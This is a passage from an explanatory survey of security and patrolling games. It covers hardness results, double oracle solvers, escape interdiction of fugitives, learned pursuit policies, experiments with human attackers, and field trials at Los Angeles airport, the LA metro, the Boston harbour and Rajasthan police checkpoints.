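With all-or-nothing capture, finding an equilibrium is NP-hard. The proof converts a logic puzzle called satisfiability into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied, where a clause is a statement such as "A is true or B is false". No known method solves it quickly in every case, even when each clause has only three parts.

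The defender passes one fork for each variable in a Boolean formula and takes its "true" or "false" branch. The attacker picks a clause and walks down a lane that belongs to it. She catches him if any branch she takes makes his clause true, so a walk that catches him in every lane gives an assignment that satisfies the formula. Choosing among walks at random doesn't remove the need for such a walk, because she is certain to catch him only if every walk she might choose would catch him in every lane. She can therefore be sure of catching him exactly when the formula can be satisfied, and a fast way to compute the value of the game would also decide whether it can.

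For example, take two variables and the four clauses "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B". Each assignment of true or false to A and B makes exactly one clause false. If the defender picks an assignment at random and the attacker picks a clause at random, the clause is false and the attacker escapes with probability 1/4, and neither can do better. Without the last clause, the defender can set both variables to true and always catch the attacker.

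This proof lets the modeller declare any two arrows close, wherever they would lie on a map, so the games it shows to be hard need not look like a city. Zhang, An and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Escape Interdiction on Transportation Networks*, had already given a proof with ordinary roads and capture at junctions, but that proof needs one police car for every variable and three for every clause.

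Even a best response can be hard to find. If the attacker mixes several walks, the defender wants one walk that meets as many of them as possible. Černý and colleagues study a model in which the defender catches the attacker only by using the same edge at the same time. They show that finding the defender's best walk includes, as a special case, the maximum satisfiability problem, which asks how to satisfy as many clauses of a logical formula as possible. So it may be hard even to check whether a proposed pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

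### Growing a small game

Most solvers deal with this by a method called double oracle, where an "oracle" is a routine that finds a best response. It works as follows:

1. Give each player a few walks.
2. Solve the small game in which the players may use only those walks.
3. Find each player's best response, among all walks, to the other's strategy in the small game.
4. If neither player gains from the new walk, stop. Otherwise add the new walks and go back to step 2.

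The three-step corridor game, with capture only in a shared room, illustrates the computation. Each player has five walks. Suppose she begins with the walk ABC and he begins with CCC, staying in room C.

| Round | Her walks | His walks | Chance of capture in the small game | She can guarantee | He can hold her to | Walk added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABC | CCC | 1 | 0 | 1 | CCB for him |
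| 2 | ABC | CCC, CCB | 0 | 0 | 1 | ABB for her |
| 3 | ABC, ABB | CCC, CCB | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | none |

In the first round she catches him in C at the last step, so he adds the walk that enters B just as she leaves it. In the second round he always uses that walk, so she adds the one that waits in B. In the third round each chooses between their two walks with equal probability, and no other walk helps either of them. This is an equilibrium of the full game, although the method used only four of the ten walks.

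The value always lies between the two guarantees, so an unfinished run is off by at most the gap between them. Černý and colleagues stop when the gap is below 0.001.

The third step, which takes nearly all the computation, finds the defender's best response with a mixed-integer programme, a linear programme in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each arrow gets an unknown that is 1 if her walk uses it and 0 if not, and the flow conditions make the chosen arrows form a path. Each walk in the attacker's mixture gets another unknown, which can be 1 only if she uses an arrow close to that walk. The programme maximises the total probability of the walks she catches, with each walk weighted by the value of its target. It stays manageable as long as the attacker's mixture contains few walks.

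The double oracle algorithm is not guaranteed to finish in a small number of rounds. In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) construct a game in which two players each name a number by choosing its binary digits. The larger number wins one point, or two points if it is larger by exactly one. Both players should name the largest number possible, but the best response to a mixture of numbers up to $t$ is never more than $t+1$, so the largest number under consideration rises by at most one per round. With 20 digits and a random start, the algorithm needs hundreds of thousands of rounds on average to find an equilibrium with one plan for each side. Their games are artificial, and they report that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough in practice. They also mention variants with a guarantee on the number of rounds for games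 written out as a tree of moves, but the tree for a patrol grows exponentially with the horizon.

### What the experiments found

Černý and colleagues tested double oracle on their four maps, with a limit of six hours per game. They compared it with a linear programme that lists every walk. The linear programme failed on games of modest size and could not solve even the smallest supply games, while double oracle solved games with about 10<sup>10</sup> walks. The equilibria it found put positive probability on only a tiny share of the walks. The final small game was at most about five times as large as this support, so the method added few unnecessary walks.

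On the Manhattan map, stopping each best-response search after one second made the method up to about three times faster, because the search usually finds a good walk quickly and spends the rest of its time proving that no better one exists. To keep the final answer reliable, the method still ran an exact search every 20 rounds and stopped only on the result of an exact search. Another test deleted walks that had gone unused for 50 rounds, but there were almost none to delete.

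Their main conclusion is that the structure of the map and the values of the targets often matter more than the size of the game. The pursuit-evasion games took longer to solve than the bomb games on the same map with the same values. In the Minnewaska poaching games, running time fell when the horizon grew enough to bring a rich habitat within reach, and in Bakhmut it rose only slightly with size. One reason is that the solver never handles the walks directly. Its best-response programmes have one whole-number unknown per arrow, and in the pursuit games the number of arrows grows only in proportion to the horizon, so the number of walks is a poor measure of difficulty. On a fixed map, though, a longer horizon usually increased the running time.

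Small supports seem to be common on real maps. *Contested Route Planning* (2025), which applies double oracle to a planner who routes traffic past an interdictor, also reports that equilibria on real maps often use relatively few plans.

Checkpoint games, in which the defender does not have to walk, have been solved on the largest maps. Jain and colleagues used double oracle for Mumbai in 2011. According to *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games* (2016), a successor called SNARES computed an optimal strategy for the city's whole road network, which has 9,503 nodes and 20,416 edges.

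### Criminals on the run

In what Zhang and colleagues call an escape interdiction game, a robber who has just left a bank tries to reach one of the exits from the city before time runs out. The police know where he started but cannot see him, and they have a few cars at known places. Each police car follows a schedule of junctions and waiting times, and the robber chooses both his route and his speed.

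A police plan that ignores traffic can cover a route on paper but get officers there too late. The travel times therefore come from a standard formula in which a road that takes time $T$ when empty takes $T(1 + 0.15\,(f/C)^4)$ when it has capacity $C$ and carries a flow $f$. A road at capacity takes 15 per cent longer to travel than an empty one, and a road at twice its capacity takes 3.4 times as long.

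Their solver is a double oracle that first looks for an improving plan with quick approximate methods and computes exact best responses only when these fail. The robber's exact response is the hardest to compute, so the solver uses it only when it has found no improvement for either side. For networks with hundreds of junctions, they use a cruder version in which each car guards one junction, the robber always drives at top speed, and the solver merges parts of the map. This version loses the full model's main advantage, that one car can cover several junctions in turn.

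Later papers changed what the police know or how their strategy is computed. In *Optimal Interdiction of Urban Criminals with the Aid of Real-Time Information*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2019) let the police track the fugitive and adjust their plans as he moves. In *Solving a Stackelberg Game on Transportation Networks in a Dynamic Crime Scenario*, Samanta, Kimura and Yokoo (2024) assumed the police can't track him, and replaced the exact steps with shortest-path searches on a time-expanded graph. They tested this method on grids, and in *MLN-EIGS*, Samanta, Kimura and colleagues (2026) tested a revised version on the street network of central Kolkata. The police commit to a strategy first in this version, but their optimal strategy is the same as if both sides chose at once, because the two sides' payoffs always add up to 1.

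For the robber's step, the 2026 method computes the probability $P(n,t)$ that a police car is at place $n$ at time $t$. It treats the robber's chance of escape along a route as the product of the factors $1-P(n,t)$. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so a shortest-path search with lengths $-\log(1-P(n,t))$ finds the best route quickly.

This step, which Samanta and colleagues call exact, is exact only if meetings at different points are independent, and the positions of a moving car are not. At the two forks, where the defender guards the same level at both, multiplying the attacker's chances of getting past each fork gives him a 1/4 chance on every route. In fact he gets through half the time if he keeps to one level, and never if he switches. The method could therefore choose a route for him that is certain to fail, and it would put the defender's chance of catching him at 3/4, when it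 is really 1/2 against his best route.

The police step is greedy. It gives each escape route found so far a colour, which marks every place and time on that route. A police car repeatedly goes to the nearest point with a colour it has not yet covered, until time runs out. If one escape route uses a side street a minute to the west, five others pass through a junction two minutes to the east, and the car has no time for both, the greedy step sends it west, where it covers one route instead of five. The method partly corrects this by building further patrols for the routes the first one missed, but a patrol that combines routes in some other order may never enter the list.

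The greedy step therefore has no bound on how far its patrol can fall short of the best one. It also weighs all the escape routes equally, regardless of how likely the robber is to use each one. A double oracle with exact responses has found an equilibrium when it stops. Here, the algorithm stops when neither approximate step produces a new strategy, which doesn't guarantee an equilibrium.

Samanta and colleagues compared a new method with an exact solver in 25 cases where four cars chase one robber on the Kolkata network, which has 461 nodes and 1,020 one-way edges. In 13 cases, the robber could not reach an exit in time by any route, so there was nothing to solve, yet the new method gave interception chances between 0.40 and 0.91. In the other 12, it ran 2 to 11 times faster than the exact solver. Its result matched the exact one in seven of these cases and was 0.09 to 0.39 lower in the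 other five.

The paper describes its approximate results as close to the exact ones, which overstates the agreement. The 12 cases include three repeats, and in two of these the approximate method gave different answers for the same input, such as 0.615 in one run and 1 in the other. The exact results were all 0 or 1, so the cases did not test how well the method randomises. The exact solver took at most about 15 seconds, so the approximation is hardly necessary for a map of this size.

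### Policies that carry over to new maps

All these methods have to be rerun from scratch when the map changes, for example when an accident closes a road. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, can avoid this by learning a policy, a rule that picks the next move from the current situation. Most of this research is about games in which the defenders see the attacker and everyone moves step by step, as in cops and robbers.

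For a known map and a small team, an exact method exists. Let $D(p,e)$ be the number of steps in which defenders at positions $p$ can be sure of catching an attacker at $e$. It is 0 where they have already caught him, and elsewhere

$$D(p,e) = 1 + \min_{p'} \max_{e'} D(p',e'),$$

where $p'$ and $e'$ range over the positions each side can reach in one step. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*, compute this table backwards from the captures and handle each position only once. But $m$ defenders on $n$ nodes have $n^{m+1}$ positions. On 200 nodes, that is 8 million for two defenders and 6.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> for five.

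They therefore train one neural network on many maps. For each training map, they first compute the exact table, then let the network play against an attacker who follows the table. Training also rewards the network for copying the defenders' moves from the table. The input describes each node by its shortest-path distance to every player, which means the same thing on any map. When they gave the network coordinates instead, its performance on new maps dropped sharply.

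The training set came from 76 artificial dungeon maps, and the tests used ten maps not used in training. Two defenders had 128 steps to get next to the attacker, who played the exact strategy. The table gives their success rates on four of the test maps and the average over all ten.

| Map | Exact table | Learned policy | Always take the shortest path to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times Square | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
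| Big Ben | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| Sydney Opera House | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| The Bund, Shanghai | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Average of ten maps | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.27 |

They also tested five defenders on maps with eight exits. They have no exact method for this case, so they trained the policy against a rule of thumb that assigns defenders to exits. The policy caught the attacker 64 per cent of the time on a grid and 65 per cent on the map of the board game Scotland Yard. Grasper, an earlier method, had been trained on both maps, but it needed ten minutes of extra tuning to match the new policy on the Scotland Yard map and did not match it on the grid.

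In *R2PS* (2026), Lu, Shi and colleagues extend the method to defenders who can see only up to two steps away. The attacker sees everything, including the defenders' next move. The defenders know where he starts, and then keep a list of the places where he may be. At each step they add the neighbouring places to the list and remove any they can see are empty. They also give each place a probability by assuming that he moves at random.

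One baseline combines these probabilities with the exact table. Another is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a form of double oracle in which reinforcement learning supplies approximate best responses. PSRO was trained on the ten test maps, which were not in the learned policy's training data. In the first three columns of results, the attacker plays the optimal strategy against defenders who see everything. In the last column, the attacker has been trained specifically to beat the learned policy.

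| Map | Exact table with probabilities | PSRO | Learned policy | Learned policy, attacker trained to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times Square | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Big Ben | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Sydney Opera House | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| The Bund, Shanghai | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Average of ten maps | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The learned policy beats PSRO on nine of the ten maps and does about as well on average as the exact table with probabilities. Its advantage over the table is speed. On larger maps of 744 to 2,065 nodes, computing the table took 6 to 139 seconds, while the policy chose each move in about a hundredth of a second. On these maps, the policy caught the attacker 33 to 76 per cent of the time.

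Lu and colleagues prove that when everyone sees everything and the attacker moves after the defenders, defenders who follow the exact table catch him within $D$ steps whatever he does. Where $D$ is infinite, he can escape for ever. The learned policy has no comparable guarantee on a new map. Its users can only look for an attacker who beats it, and failing to find one does not show that none exists. In the 2025 tests, attackers who trained against the policy did no better than the exact attacker. With partial sight they did much better, and since their training is also approximate, the policy's true worst case may be lower than the last column of the table.

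Such methods have been hard to compare because each group tends to choose its own maps and rules. *GraphChase* (2025) provides a common platform on which researchers can set the network, the number of players and their starting positions. *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs* (2026), the newest approach, returns to exact solutions for games with several players on each side. It splits the game into smaller ones with few players, solves those in advance, and uses the results to guide a search through possible moves during play.

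## Tests with people and in deployed patrols

An equilibrium patrol gives the defender a guarantee against an attacker who knows the patrol probabilities and responds perfectly. Real attackers may know little about the patrol and choose badly, and real officers have to interrupt their patrols to write tickets.

### People as attackers

In *The Impact of Adversarial Knowledge on Adversarial Planning in Perimeter Patrol*, Agmon, Sadov and colleagues had 68 computer science students attack a simulated perimeter. Four evenly spaced robots circle a treasure, and the student picks a section to break through, which takes a known number of steps. At each step the robots either keep going or turn around together, and turning takes them a step. The defender chooses only the probability of turning.

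Against an attacker who picks a section at random, the robots should never turn, because turning wastes time and takes them back over sections they have just checked. If the robots are 12 sections apart and a break-in takes 11 steps, the chances of catching him are:

| Patrol | Average over all sections | Worst-protected section |
|---|---|---|
| Never turns | 0.92 | 0 |
| Turns at random, as is best against a fully informed attacker | 0.58 | 0.43 |

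The students first chose a section to attack from a still picture, then chose again after watching the patrol for five seconds. Finally they played for three minutes, attacking as often as they liked and seeing whether each attempt worked. With the still picture, the patrol that never turned caught the most attackers. After five seconds, it did about as well on average as the random patrol and a compromise that seldom turned. In the last stage, the random patrol clearly beat the compromise. In the two of the six settings where the compromise never turned, it caught at least 30 per cent of attempts over the whole three minutes, but only 20 per cent after the first half-minute.

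Even the still picture contained useful information, because it showed which way the robots faced. In the 12-section example, 28 per cent of the students chose the one section that a robot reaches too late if it never turns, compared with the 8 per cent expected from random choices. That patrol would therefore have caught 72 per cent of them, rather than the 92 per cent expected if they had chosen at random.

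With the equilibrium patrol, the defender therefore catches fewer uninformed attackers but is protected against informed ones. The experiment probably exaggerates how fast attackers become informed, because the students could fail repeatedly without penalty and a burglar usually can't.

### Attackers who make mistakes

In a zero-sum game, an attacker's mistakes cannot hurt a defender who plays her equilibrium strategy. When the two sides value the targets differently, his mistakes can hurt her because her plan may rely on steering him, as the museum guard steered the thief towards the insured crown.

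Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested this with 218 people and a game modelled on security at Los Angeles airport. Three guards protected eight doors, and the player picked one to attack, winning or losing 15 cents per point. The equilibrium plan came from the method the airport used at the time. The table shows the defender's points in one of the game's four versions, when players knew the exact probability of a guard at each door.

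| Her plan | If he attacks where the plan predicts | If he attacks the worst door for her | Average against the players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.39 | −5 | −2.19 |
| Robust | −0.30 | −5 | −0.33 |
| Best worst case | −1.63 | −1.63 | −1.63 or better |

The equilibrium plan predicted that players would choose one particular door, but only one in eight did, the same share as random guessing would give. The plan left two other doors nearly or completely unguarded because a perfect attacker would not choose them, and the defender lost about five points for each attack there.

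The robust plan allows for an attacker who settles for any door within 2.5 points of his best. It also assumes that people who have seen little of a patrol lean towards thinking that all doors are equally guarded. If the true probability of a guard at door $i$ is $c_i$, the attacker acts as if it were

$$\alpha\cdot\tfrac{3}{8} + (1-\alpha)\,c_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. When players had seen nothing, $\alpha = 1$ gave the best results in all four versions. In one of them, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 improved the defender's average from −1.46 to 0.7.

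The comparison favours the robust plan because Pita and colleagues designed three of the versions so that small mistakes by the attacker would greatly reduce the defender's payoff, and because they tuned $\alpha$ partly after seeing results. In the third version, the equilibrium plan beat the robust plan against fully informed players until the researchers tried a new value of $\alpha$. In the fourth version, which was zero-sum, the equilibrium plan did best against fully informed players, as theory predicts. Against players who had watched only five rounds, a plan that exploited their bias did better than the equilibrium plan.

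Another approach is to predict the attacker's mistakes. In the quantal response model, the attacker chooses target $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda U_i}$, where $U_i$ is his expected gain there. If $\lambda$ is 0, he is equally likely to choose any target, and he comes closer to a best response as $\lambda$ grows. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the museum thief tries for the manuscript 6 per cent of the time when the guard follows the equalising rule, though a thief who always played a best response never would.

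An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) used this model in *PROTECT*, a system that schedules US Coast Guard patrols. Coast Guard experts thought a broad range of $\lambda$ plausible, and the designers settled on 0.5 to 4 and planned for 1.5. In simulations of Boston harbour, this plan did better than the equilibrium plan throughout that range. The simulated attackers also followed the quantal response model, so the result shows that the plan still does better when $\lambda$ is wrong within this range, but not that terrorists behave this way.

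A defender with enough records of past attacks can learn the attacker's habits. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) tests a method that trains a model of the attacker to improve the defender's payoff. The usual method first fits the model to the attacks as accurately as possible and then plans the defence. The data come from an earlier experiment with 44 games on 8 targets and 44 on 24 targets, with 30 to 45 human attacks per game. With 20 training games on 8 targets, the new method gained the defender 33 per cent more than the usual method, but with fewer than 10 it did worse. Because the attacks were already on record, the gain depends on an estimate of how people would have responded to the new patrols.

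### An attacker who learns when to strike

In *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, the attacker is a neural network that starts each trial with no information about the patrol. It observes where every robot is and how long ago each place was last visited. Once enough time has passed for an attack begun at a given moment to finish, the attacker can tell whether it would have succeeded, and it trains on these examples. It observes for at least half the available time, then waits until its chance of finding another good opening before time runs out drops below 99.9 per cent. After that, it attacks at the first opening it predicts.

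The simulations used three maps, teams of 1 to 12 robots and attacks lasting 30 to 180 seconds. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against each patrol method. The last column is for a theoretical attacker who can foresee the robots' moves.

| How the robots choose where to go | Attacker strikes at random | Strikes as a robot leaves | Learns | Foresees everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
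| Share out places by auction | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Estimate which places have waited longest | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Learn from experience | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Pick a neighbouring place at random | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

With an hour available, the learning attacker succeeded 76 per cent of the time and the random one 52 per cent, so learning halved the share of attacks that the robots stopped. With only five minutes, the success rates were 60 and 53 per cent. Larger teams stopped more attacks, but 12 robots still let through 44 per cent of the learner's attacks and 25 per cent of the random ones.

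The robots that moved at random did worst against the learner. Their next step was unpredictable, but they left large areas unvisited for long periods, and the network could detect when that happened. A random patrol also needs good coverage, which an equilibrium strategy provides. None of the four patrols was an equilibrium strategy, so the test gives little evidence of how one would perform.

The test also favours the attacker. He sees the whole building, and he counts never attacking as no worse than getting caught, whereas a real thief could give up. A smaller test used recordings of three real robots moving at random round an office. For attacks of 90 seconds in a 20-minute window, the learner succeeded 84 per cent of the time and the random attacker 72 per cent. For 30-second attacks, the learner succeeded 92 per cent of the time, while striking as a robot left worked every time. With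 only 25 recordings, these differences are uncertain.

### Offences common enough to count

Serious attacks are so rare that counting them cannot show whether a patrol works. A harbour that expects one attack in fifty years has an 82 per cent chance of a decade without one. If a new schedule halves the risk, that chance rises only to 90 per cent. Alpern and colleagues reasonably plan as if an attack will come, but that assumption does not help anyone check the plan. Field trials with real offenders have therefore dealt with common offences, such as drunk driving and fare evasion.

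The strongest test is a randomised trial in Rajasthan, India, reported in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019). Some police stations kept their sobriety checkpoints at the best location, and others rotated them among three locations. According to CEBCP's *Neighborhood*, a summary of the trial, the checkpoints ran from 7pm to 10pm, one to three times a week, for one to three months. Rotating checkpoints cut night accidents by 17 per cent and night deaths by 25 per cent, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect.

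Drivers had learned where the police stood and changed their behaviour. Banerjee (2017) adds in the trial's registry entry that the best policy would put half the checks on roads that initially had less offending, an estimate from a fitted model of how drivers learn. The trial measured harm itself, and it supports the main premise of these games, that offenders respond to patrols. But it used a simple rotation, so it doesn't show that an equilibrium schedule would do better than simple rotation.

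The Los Angeles metro did test a computed schedule. Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Security Games in the Field*, ran fare inspections on the Blue Line on 21 weekdays in 2013. Pairs of officers followed a game-theoretic schedule on 11 days and a schedule that chose every move with equal odds on 10, without knowing which they had. The results per half-hour were:

| | Game-theoretic schedule | Equal odds |
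|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.8 | 60.9 |
| Warnings, fines and arrests | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| Share of checked passengers caught | 16% | 16% |

The difference in captures was statistically significant, but officers caught the same share of the passengers they checked under both schedules. Almost all the gain came from checking more people, because the game-theoretic schedule sent officers more often to busy trains and stations. A schedule that always sent officers to the busiest places might have done as well over three weeks, but Delle Fave and colleagues had no time to test one. They expect riders would eventually learn such a schedule, but the trial was too short for riders to learn either of the schedules it tested.

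Captures are also an awkward measure of success. A patrol that persuaded every rider to buy a ticket would catch nobody.

### Officers who fall behind schedule

Fines and requests for help delayed the Los Angeles officers 34 times in 27 hours of patrol, by 12 minutes on average. With a train roughly every six minutes, a typical delay means missing two trains, so the officers can't follow the rest of a fixed schedule.

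The schedule therefore has to give a next move from any station at any time. In the time-expanded graph, a delay moves the officer to the same place at a later time, and the plan gives probabilities for her next move from there. She presses a button on a phone to draw a new schedule. Delle Fave and colleagues computed plans under different assumptions about delays of 6 to 30 minutes, simulated each plan under all of those assumptions, and kept the one whose worst result was best.

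Officers could also use the button to leave a spot they thought unproductive. They did so on 8 of the 10 days with the equal-odds schedule and never with the game-theoretic one. Even with these changes, they caught fewer people using the equal-odds schedule.

Delays also change how often the defender covers each target. If the museum guard plans to watch the crown two-thirds of the time but other duties take a tenth of the night away from that watch, the thief's expected gain at the crown rises from 3.33 to 4.33. An equilibrium plan is vulnerable to such errors because it makes many targets equally attractive, so a shortfall at any of them gives the attacker a better option. In the Boston simulations, An and colleagues let coverage differ from the plan by up to 0.1 or 0.2. The quantal response plan then did better than the equilibrium plan at every $\lambda$ they tried, because it usually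 has just one weakest target and errors elsewhere matter less.

### Airports, harbours and reserves

ARMOR has scheduled road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport since August 2007. *Deployed ARMOR protection* describes how staff can override its schedules and how the system warns them when their changes make the patrols less random. In Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016), Milind Tambe, one of its developers, calls this and related systems successful and still in use, but can't discuss how they work. Long use shows that staff find a system practical, but it is weak evidence that the system stops attacks.

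In a counter-terrorism exercise on the Los Angeles metro, 80 officers in 14 teams guarded ten stations. In the morning they followed a schedule written by hand, and in the afternoon they followed a computed one. Security experts who did not know which schedule was in use rated security every half-hour. The computed schedule scored higher on all 11 questions, but the difference was significant on only four.

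Both schedules had the same number of team visits. The computed schedule specified which level of a station teams should patrol and assigned the strongest team to the most important stations. Human planners could have done the same, but their simpler schedule already took them a whole day to make. The exercise lasted one day, and the time of day may have affected the ratings.

In Boston, An and colleagues compared Coast Guard patrols before and after PROTECT came into use in April 2011. Before PROTECT, the boats went out much less on one day of the week and much more on another, and they sometimes visited valuable areas less often than minor ones. Afterwards, the weekly pattern disappeared and the valuable areas consistently got more visits. A Coast Guard team that plays terrorists judged that the patrols had become a better deterrent. With no extra boats, crews also began to report illicit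 activity where there had been no documented reports before.

The patrol records are good evidence that the schedule became less predictable. The other changes are harder to attribute to the schedule, because the Coast Guard also redrew the patrol areas and gave crews better guidance, and there was no comparison port. More reports of illicit activity could mean better patrols or more crime.

Users can also mistake a random schedule for a faulty one. Coast Guard staff asked why no patrol had started at 4am or 4pm in a 60-day test. If each day's patrol is equally likely to start in any of the 24 hours, a given hour has an 8 per cent chance of not being used in 60 days, so on average about two hours will be missing.

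Krever and colleagues also credit security games with helping to protect 2,500 square kilometres of conservation land. Ranger patrols are hard to evaluate because the rangers collect most of the evidence. If they find more snares after their schedule changes, poachers may be setting more or the rangers may be looking in better places. Assigning schedules to areas at random and counting the animals independently would help distinguish these explanations.
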